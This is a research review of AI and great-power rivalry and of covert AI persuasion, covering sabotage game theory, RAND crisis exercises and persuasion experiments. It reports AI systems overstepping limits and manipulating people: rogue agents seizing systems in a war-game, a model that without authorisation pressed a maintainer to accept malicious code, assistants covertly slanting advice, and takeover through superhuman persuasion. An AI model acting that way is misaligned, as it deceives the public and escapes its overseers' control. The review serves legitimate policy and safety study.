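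The objections do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. RAND's scenario of war over AI depends on similar fears. Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken belief that a rival is about to win could lead a state to attack. The threat of sabotage could therefore make war more likely even if it is too uncertain to prevent a race.

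### Root's model of rivalry

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study what the United States and China might do. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries can cooperate or sabotage each other. Each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. An earlier RAND study applied the same game to the choice between rushing to AGI and working together to manage its risks.

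The following payoffs are invented, but they form a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| The US cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. In Root's model, too, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

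Cooperation is often easier when countries play such a game repeatedly, because a country that sabotages now can expect retaliation later. If a single act of sabotage in the example ends cooperation for good, both countries should cooperate as long as they value each round at least a third as much as the one before it.

Root nevertheless finds that repeated play, wonder weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all increase the incentive to compete. In the example, sabotaging a cooperative rival could bring a wonder weapon worth 50 points instead of a gain of 4. Cooperation would then make sense only if each country valued the next round at least 96% as much as the present one. If the weapon ended the contest, a country could sabotage its rival without fearing the consequences in later rounds.

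Root then adds dangers that both countries share, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others. Suppose that a country that chooses sabotage also rushes its own research, and that the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 points. If China cooperates, the United States now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States gets −2 by cooperating and −3 by sabotaging. Cooperation is now the better choice in both cases. Root concludes that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

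The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If sabotage usually failed or led to damaging retaliation, a country's payoff for attacking a cooperative rival might be less than 4. A payoff below 3 would remove the temptation to attack, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about whether sabotage would work therefore also apply to Root's first model. The shared risks help only if leaders believe in them, and in a crisis the American and Chinese governments might judge them very differently.

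### Riding out the race, or speeding it up

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where a country whose forces can ride out an attack and still respond need not fire first. For AI, this would mean making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

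If a company kept secure copies of its models in several places and could move its work after losing a data centre, an attack would achieve less, so a rival would have less reason to try one. A government that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would also have less reason to panic.

The strategy conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. If both countries protected their projects well, neither could use sabotage to stop the other from pursuing dominance. Frelinger and Mueller's approach is therefore safer if a country can survive being second to AGI, as Fearon and Weisiger believe, than if the winner gains a decisive advantage. Some wonder weapons might leave rivals no time to develop a counter.

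Kreps argues that faster progress could make relations between the great powers more stable by shortening the period in which governments know that AGI may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She considers a long period of such uncertainty the greatest danger. When states cannot distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones, they tend to assume the worst, so each side's precautions frighten the other. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

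AGI might then help governments avoid mistakes. Before imposing a blockade, for instance, leaders could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and where it might lead. Kreps suggests that rivals could build separate systems but agree on common ways of testing them, so that their forecasts would have something in common even if their intentions differed.

Kreps's argument assumes moderate openness. Governments would need to see at least test results and the scale of training, though not the models themselves. She suggests that outsiders could verify some of this by monitoring computing power and electricity use. She admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival is secretive.

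This assumption is the hardest part of the argument to accept. Anthropic withheld evidence about its research speed because the evidence might help competitors, and a government in a close race would have even stronger reasons for secrecy. Uncertainty might continue even after AGI arrives, because experts disagree about what counts as AGI. If progress is both fast and secret, governments will face larger surprises and have less time to interpret them.

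Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will become more serious as armies and intelligence agencies adopt AI. Both could be partly right, since moving faster might shorten the most uncertain period while making an accident during it more likely.

### What officials and experts did in simulated crises

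RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations in which people respond to disruption caused by advanced AI. In its published "Day After" exercises, 10 to 16 people usually spend two hours advising the president. They receive a briefing on a crisis, discuss what to do, and then learn how events have developed.

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first half of the scenario, according to Predd and colleagues, intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

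Participants were unsure whether either claim was true, and they disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage favoured aggressive responses, some of which would require bypassing normal government procedures. Those most worried about falling behind recommended speeding up American progress or obstructing China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

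The same evidence therefore led to opposite policies, depending on beliefs about AGI that no participant could test. This supports Mueller's point that perceptions matter. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a breakthrough gave its owner a lasting advantage, but neither economic nor military theory yet offers a reliable way to do this.

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives.

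RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025, with a different group each time and 50 people in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them senior, and the other 33 were analysts. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had only one among its 12 members.

In the exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), all four groups tried to work out whether China was behind the attack, because the answer would determine their response. Participants would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to prevent further action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to secure networks and stop it spreading. Doing both would be very hard. Wrongly blaming China in the first few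 days could set the United States against the country whose help it most needed.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. Participants doubted that the government could do enough of this in time. It lacked a good list of vulnerable systems, and it would need companies' help to shut them down. In the second half of every run, participants wanted to attack the AI agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics and could do great damage themselves.

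These exercises show how people reason with little information and time. They are weak evidence of how likely such crises are, because RAND wrote the events in advance and chose scenarios that would raise difficult questions. The Robot Insurgency runs also had no player representing Beijing. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two congressional committees were asked to play the American side in a cyber crisis. They faced an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent gave participants an opponent that reacted, but a model trained on past operations may be a poor guide to Chinese decisions in an unprecedented crisis.

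### Talks between the United States and China

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that traditional arms control would not work well for AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but civilian and military AI often do the same things and run on the same equipment. To verify limits on military AI, inspectors would have to examine many of a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by using separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would be easier to check than a general limit on AI, but a country could still develop a dangerous system and call it civilian.

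Rivals need less trust to set up a channel for talking to each other. Participants in all four runs of Robot Insurgency thought that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel before any crisis. Fearon also sees a shared interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists. He compares it with the American and Soviet interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but warns that AI would be much harder to monitor because it has many valuable civilian uses.

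According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Contacts continued that autumn. CNAS recommends putting AGI on the agenda and expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in constant tension. Such talks are most promising for dangers that threaten both countries, because each would want to hear quickly if the other had lost control of an AI system. They are less likely to prevent a bid for dominance, since a government that believed it was about to gain a decisive lead would have strong reason to keep that secret.

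## How could AI steer a population without its knowledge?

Most writers on covert steering describe ordinary influence that reaches many people, hides its source or purpose, and costs far less than it did when humans had to do the work. This is a much weaker claim than AI controlling people's minds, which Fearon thought unlikely and set aside in his case for nuclear deterrence. The writers describe five routes: fake crowds, slanted assistants, altered feeds, personal relationships and advice to leaders.

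### Networks of AI-run personas

Most people can't check for themselves whether a policy is good, so they rely partly on what others seem to think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator could exploit this reliance with a malicious AI swarm. The paper defines such a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

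The agents first join many separate online communities and become familiar to their members. They then introduce the same idea in each one, in different words, and endorse one another's posts. Real members see what appear to be people from different backgrounds reaching the same view independently, and take this as a sign that the view is common or correct. Some adopt the view and pass it on, so real people do much of the spreading.

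AI could steer a population by making opinions look independent when they are not. If nine people each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if one operator controls all nine, their majority opinion provides no more information than one person's.

Basic AI influence campaigns already exist. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, report that Iran, China and groups in Israel have used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts and post from them, although the results were crude. Winning trust inside a community is harder. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at the risks for Africa, argues that effective operations still depend on networks of local people, so mixed teams of humans and AI are more likely than fully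 automated campaigns.

### Slanted answers from AI assistants

A company that controls a popular AI assistant could sway public opinion through the assistant's answers, without using fake people. Suppose millions of users ask the assistant about a pension reform they know little about. If the company has trained or instructed it to favour the reform, it might mention the benefits first and describe the costs briefly. Every sentence could be true. Each user gets a slightly different answer in private, so nobody outside the company sees the overall pattern.

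*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that a developer could slant a model's answers just by choosing what to train it on. A slant can also arise by accident. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. Because slants can be accidental, a dishonest developer could blame a deliberate one on a flaw in training if users discovered it.

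Outsiders can also influence an assistant by filling the web with material for it to learn from or look up. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and suspect it is the purpose of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a US Senate candidate in the autumn of 2026. An outsider has much less control than the developer, because it cannot choose which users see the claim and the developer can block the source.

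### Feeds, search tools and edited posts

Social media platforms decide which posts people see, and many now also use AI to rewrite or explain those posts. If a platform shows one side of an argument slightly more often, users may conclude that this side is more popular and talk about it more themselves.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models from five families to improve human-written posts while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions the posts expressed, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism.

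Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled how such shifts could spread. In their model, an opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, people average their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and the opinions they see from others, with weight 1 − *λ*. The AI edits every opinion, moving it part of the way toward a point *ν* that it treats as neutral. Other people see an opinion *x* as *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *m* is the share of the original that remains after editing.

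If everyone has the same *λ* and exerts the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually shifts by the size of the AI's one-off change multiplied by:

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose average support for a policy is 40 on a scale of 100, and the AI shifts the opinion expressed in every post a tenth of the way toward 70. On average, posts then look 3 points more favourable than their authors are. How far people's opinions eventually shift depends on how firmly they hold their original ones.

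| Weight on original opinion (*λ*) | Multiplier | Eventual shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.2 points |
| 30% | 1.9 | 5.7 points |
| 10% | 4.7 | 14 points |

The shift in opinion can grow because people who read the altered posts change their minds a little, and the AI then alters what they write next. In simulations on real social networks where 60% of users let an AI edit their posts, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off change. Unlike the simulated users, real ones might learn to ignore posts that sound like AI, and they also get opinions from places where no AI edits them.

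A platform can change the direction of the slant with very little effort. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested instructions that X had published for Grok, its AI model, to follow when explaining posts. Grok's explanations of 78 posts about abortion favoured the pro-life side. The researchers traced this to one guideline, which called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". They found no statistically significant bias without it. They could run this test because X had published the instructions, but a platform trying to hide a slant would keep its instructions secret.

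European law might not prevent such a slant either. The European Union's AI Act has strict rules for AI intended to influence elections, but Tsirtsis and colleagues note that a general writing aid has no such declared purpose.

### Personal relationships with chatbots

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year may tell it about money worries, family quarrels and fears about the future. The chatbot could learn which arguments persuade that person and bring up politics only when it fits the conversation. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* cites research showing that people reveal more to a system that seems human. People also tend to be less suspicious of a friend's advice than of an advertisement.

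Strong attachment to general-purpose assistants seems rare so far. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 interactions with its model Claude, dependency in 1 in 2,500, and users treating the model as an authority over them in 1 in 3,900. Some of these users called it "Master" or "Guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, about 83,000 would still involve emotional attachment at that rate, but an operator could not sway most of an electorate through such attachment. The rates could be higher for apps sold as companions.

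### Influence on leaders and officials

Some decisions depend on a few dozen people, so an operator could try to influence them instead of the public. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the AI would be more like an adviser than a salesman. Officials would trust it because its advice was usually excellent and ignoring it would put them at a disadvantage. The danger would be the rare piece of advice that served someone else, which they might not notice or have time to investigate.

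An Anthropic experiment suggests how AI could steer people without their knowledge. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 50 people trained in data analysis used an AI agent to advise a fictional farming co-operative. The researchers had secretly chosen the agent's recommendations by tossing coins. Participants followed 86% of the recommendations, but only 15% of participants said afterwards that the agent had influenced them. They knew nothing about farming and had little at stake, so a minister with strong views on taxation might be harder to sway.

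Leaders already have advisers with hidden agendas, and they protect themselves by consulting several. That protection weakens if every adviser has used the same AI to prepare. Anthropic's researchers warn that the advisers' apparent consensus could then come from the model, and that "the same bias would shape many results at once".

An operator could also target junior people who control access to something valuable. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an incident in which a model, without authorisation, tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code so that it could solve a cybersecurity challenge.

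| Route | What the operator must control | What the target would notice | Does it need better AI than today's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run personas | Many accounts that platforms fail to remove | Ordinary-looking people who happen to agree | Not for crude campaigns; perhaps for winning lasting trust |
| Slanted assistants | The model, its instructions or the sources it reads | Helpful answers that lean one way | No |
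| Feeds and edited posts | A large platform | Some topics and views coming up more often | No |
| Personal relationships | A chatbot that people confide in | A companion that sometimes talks about politics | Not for a small minority of users; probably for most people |
| Leaders and officials | The AI tools that a government relies on | Good advice, with occasional errors | Not for single judgements; probably for long-term strategy |

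### Five conditions for covert steering

An operator with the right access could still fail to change anything. To steer a population without its knowledge, a campaign has to meet five conditions at the same time:

- Reach. Enough of the relevant people must encounter the campaign and pay attention to it.
- Effect per person. The campaign must change what some of them believe or do.
- Persistence. The change must last until a decision that matters.
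- A common direction. The changes must mostly favour the same outcome.
- Concealment. People must not find out who is behind the campaign or what it is for while they can still respond.

Suppose a campaign reaches 20% of voters before a referendum and moves 5% of those from No to Yes. If half of them still favour Yes on voting day, the campaign has gained 0.5% of the electorate. If its messages also annoy one voter into switching to No for every two it gains, the net gain is 0.25%. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between Yes and No changes by twice that, or half a percentage point. That could decide a very close referendum, but not one that stood at 55% to 45%.

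These numbers multiply, so one weak condition can ruin a campaign that is strong on all the others. Improving one condition also tends to worsen another.

Concealment limits the effect on each person, because a chatbot that is hiding its purpose cannot argue its case at length. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which hidden persuasion over that period moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for one openly persuasive conversation. However, it is hard to get people to take part in open conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention, while only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one American campaign replied to its chatbot.

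A covert campaign also becomes harder to keep secret as it reaches more people. Suppose each person who encounters a campaign has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of discovering it and proving it to others. A campaign that reaches 10,000 people then has a 90% chance of staying secret, but one that reaches a million has only about a 1-in-22,000 chance. An operator that owns an assistant or a platform can hide a campaign better because users cannot easily compare what each of them has seen, so the main risk is that an employee will reveal it.

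Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike, so a swarm of AI personas has to vary its messages, which makes it hard to keep them all serving the same goal. The swarm might tell pensioners that a reform will protect their income and young workers that it will cut their taxes, which works only as long as both messages lead to the same vote. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to test messages constantly and keep the ones that get the best response. But a message that gets attention may not help the operator, and agents that learned from clicks alone could drift toward whatever made people angry.

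How long a change in opinion lasts matters less when the target is a decision that is hard to reverse. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) found that an AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories, but that later corrections reversed the effect. A campaign that shifts opinion for two weeks before a referendum may therefore succeed even if journalists expose it a month after the vote. A plan to change a country's values over twenty years would be more vulnerable, because corrections could undo its effects at any point during that time.

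Steering a population through its leaders requires influencing only a few people and needs no fake accounts. But leaders have staff, rivals and intelligence services that check what they hear. Whether this route is easier than the others depends on how much of that checking leaders also leave to AI.

### How influence becomes national power

A state gains power from covert steering only if changed opinions lead to changed actions. Those actions depend on whether the state is steering its own people or a rival's.

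A government could covertly steer its own population to reduce protest or to win acceptance of higher taxes and conscription. Governments often regulate or own the platforms, which helps them reach many people and sustain the effort. They may also be able to make dissent less visible without changing anyone's mind. Schroeder and colleagues describe how thousands of personas could harass a journalist or dissident in what looks like a spontaneous public reaction. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone could show that the critics were not real.

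A regime can be stable without being powerful. North Korea's government, for example, has survived for decades with a tiny economy. A government that fakes public support also makes it harder to find out what people really think, which brings back the dictator's dilemma in another form. If the public appears contented, officials may not notice a food shortage or realize that a war is unpopular until people protest.

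Division is the easiest aim when targeting a foreign population, because the operator can support both sides of a quarrel and doesn't have to move everyone toward the same view. It may not even need to change beliefs. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about.

AI could also be used to paralyze a society by weakening trust in its institutions. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm of AI agents could gradually spread doubts about electoral commissions, courts and official statistics. If enough people stopped trusting vote counts, the losing side might reject an election result, and the public might accept emergency measures such as postponing the next vote. Some operators with this aim might welcome exposure, because news of a vast fake campaign would give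 people another reason to distrust what they read.

Changing a rival's policy is the hardest aim, because it needs all five conditions plus a government that responds to public opinion. Suppose country A covertly reduces support in country B for a defence treaty from 52% to 48%. B's leaders may sign it anyway. If they don't, A's gain depends on how much the treaty would have restrained A, and B's other rivals also gain without having run the campaign. If B discovers the operation, its public may support the treaty more strongly than before.

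Interest in these tools extends beyond authoritarian governments. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the United States was interested in using AI-generated propaganda overseas, and that the stated aims of the Pentagon document it described included suppressing "dissenting arguments". CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* also considers AI agents for American information operations, and compares the opportunity with the Roman emperor Augustus's skill in timing and targeting his messages.

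The global influence over information that CNAS describes would cover allies and neutral countries as well as rivals. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a common historical argument for expecting the leader in AI to gain this influence. Britain's industrial lead helped spread its language, law and institutions, so an AI lead might spread China's model of controlling information, or America's alternative.

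CNAS's cost-effectiveness test for AGI is also relevant to covert influence. A government that wants a neighbour's vote at the United Nations could offer a trade deal, finance a railway or bribe an official. A hidden campaign to change the neighbour's public opinion would take longer, and its sponsor would have trouble telling whether it had worked. CNAS also recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and protect social cohesion at home and abroad. If mass unemployment or other upheaval had already divided a country, a foreign campaign would need to do less.

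### Would competing campaigns cancel out?

Many states, parties and companies have access to capable AI, so their campaigns might offset one another, much as rival advertisements do. If one campaign moves a country's average opinion 2 points toward a policy and another moves it 2 points away, the average does not change. Free Chinese models make this offsetting more likely. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Iran and the groups in Israel used the same kind of downloadable models for their campaigns as China did.

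Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning AI swarms could neutralise hostile ones. Posts that provoke outrage or fear usually spread further than careful ones, and responsible groups would refuse to impersonate or deceive people. Even two equally strong campaigns could do damage if one persuaded mainly the left and the other mainly the right. Average opinion would stay the same while the two sides moved apart, which would suit an operator that wanted division.

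The argument also assumes that both sides can reach the same people. A voter may see advertisements from every party but ask only one assistant which party's tax plan makes sense. If one company or country supplied most of the world's assistants, it could slant the answers with no rival in the conversation to object. This is the clearest way a lead in AI could produce a lead in covert influence. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly argues that companies such as OpenAI could give enormous leverage to anyone who controlled them and wanted power.

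No supplier has that position in late 2026. American companies compete with one another and with Chinese models that anyone can run, and a government that distrusted a foreign assistant could ban it. But competition protects people less when the competing models share the same biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from different companies, possibly because the companies train them on much of the same internet text. If so, someone who planted enough material on the web might slant several assistants at once.

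### Does superhuman persuasion require mind control?

In the referendum example, the effect on each person was small, but much of the worry about future AI is that such effects could grow sharply. This can sound like science fiction in which an AI finds the exact words to make anyone do anything.

Linch (2026), in the Forethought article *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, defines superhuman persuasion as doing meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. Linch's examples are an AI better at politics than Bill Clinton and better at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier. Neither man could hypnotise his opponents, yet both had great influence. An AI with their skill could also talk to millions of people at once. A human canvasser who had 20 conversations a day would need 137 years to have a million.

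For Linch, persuasion includes building relationships, directing people's attention and changing what they expect others to do, as well as winning arguments. Suppose ten generals would each join a coup only if they thought six others would. An AI that convinced each of them that the others would join could cause the coup without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

Honest persuasion could also be very effective. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both its operator and the listener. For example, a state's AI might find a port deal that would make one region of a rival country richer and less willing to follow its capital. The region's leaders could check every figure and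 still not realize that the deal was meant to weaken the capital's influence over them.

Experiments give some support to the view that AI can out-persuade skilled people without any mysterious power. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attribute AI's advantage over expert persuaders to its ability to produce a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This explanation fits short text conversations better than diplomacy, where trust, timing and the power to make concessions often matter more than the number of facts.

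Sceptics doubt that AI could be much more persuasive than the best humans. Few famous politicians have repeated their success in another country or period, which suggests that circumstances matter more than talent. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives another reason for doubt. Persuading others has probably helped humans survive and reproduce for a long time, so evolution may already have made people good at it, whereas programming offered no such advantage. These arguments suggest a limit on how much better an AI could be in a single conversation. They apply less to an advantage that comes from reading everything a person has written, or from holding a million conversations at once.

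Linch also concedes that AI's skill at persuasion in experiments has not yet given it similar influence in the real world. Linch rates mid-2026 AI systems between professional and peak human level in laboratory tests, but between the median human and professionals in real settings. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the usual rate for office work, while software companies, whose tasks AI does well, have adopted it much faster. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise expects that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than demonstrating it.

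Linch worries mainly that an AI could use superhuman persuasion to take power for itself, and considers such persuasion important in many of the earliest routes to a takeover. For a state hoping to use it against a rival, much would depend on when it arrives. Tadepalli recalls that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. After METR's findings on the speed of AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research. If it comes afterwards, the country that has it may already be far ahead in science and weapons, and persuasion would add to that lead.

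## How far does AI change people's minds in experiments?

Forecasts of superhuman persuasion start from how persuasive AI is now, which researchers have mostly measured with one kind of experiment. They ask people how much they agree with a statement, such as one about rent control. Some participants then chat with an AI that argues for the statement, while a control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the question again, and any difference between the groups should come from the argument.

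Researchers report these effects in points, which can mean two things. In most of these studies, people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and a 10-point effect means the average rating rose by 10. In others, researchers count supporters, and a 10-point effect means an extra one in ten people backs the policy. No fixed rule converts one into the other, because a small rise in everyone's rating might turn many opponents, or none, into supporters.

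### Which methods persuade most?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in a typical version of the test, moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

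The researchers tested eight persuasion strategies on the models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including "moral reframing", which fits an argument to the listener's values.

Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive. Knowing a participant's politics, background and reasons for holding a view added about 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the much larger British study. A chatbot that someone confides in for a year would know far more than a few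 facts and a paragraph of reasons, and these tests don't show how well it could use that knowledge.

Another method was to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, then use it to pick the best of at least a dozen drafts at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. A country with few chips could therefore build a persuasive model, which makes a lead in this field hard to keep.

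Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when they told it to argue with facts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing, and that about 30% of the claims it produced would be inaccurate.

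The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An operator can apparently influence people just as well with many true statements, which would leave fact-checkers little to expose.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policies. In a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. After three rounds of messages, support for the AI's candidate had risen by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved almost 4 points towards her (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*,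 2025).

Effects were larger when the researchers repeated the test before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* gives the number of participants as about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in ten participants in those countries said their voting intention had changed, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, in a test on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

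Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. The American chatbot result is an average on a scale, not a share of the vote, so its larger size doesn't by itself show that chatbots persuade people more than advertising does. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the study measured persuasion among people who had agreed to hear a case. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stay factual.

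### AI against debaters and canvassers

Whether 10 points is a lot depends partly on what a skilled human could achieve in the same chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with five groups of human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. Prizes of up to £1,000 gave every group of persuaders except the ordinary online workers a strong reason to try.

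| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
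| AI | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

The debaters even chose the issues. Of the people who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. No individual debater or online worker had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

AI's advantage came largely from volume. It sent an average of 294 words almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length, it lost its lead, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were bad at spotting false claims. Those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

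The contest suited AI in some ways. Everyone typed, nobody could paste in prepared text, and the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. The human persuaders therefore couldn't use tone of voice, as a canvasser at the door can, or rely on years of trust, as a friend can. Written conversation is still a realistic test, since campaigns and influence operations use it.

### Do people act on their new opinions, and do the opinions last?

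A state that wants to influence a rival needs people to act, for example by voting, protesting or refusing to serve. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can prompt action in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Among 14,779 people, they found that AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A campaign might therefore shift opinion polls but change few votes, or get people to act without changing what they believe.

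In the contest with human experts, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and AI increased it by 21 pence. However, participants were only deciding whether to give away part of a small bonus, and someone deciding whether to join a strike or resist a draft has much more to lose.

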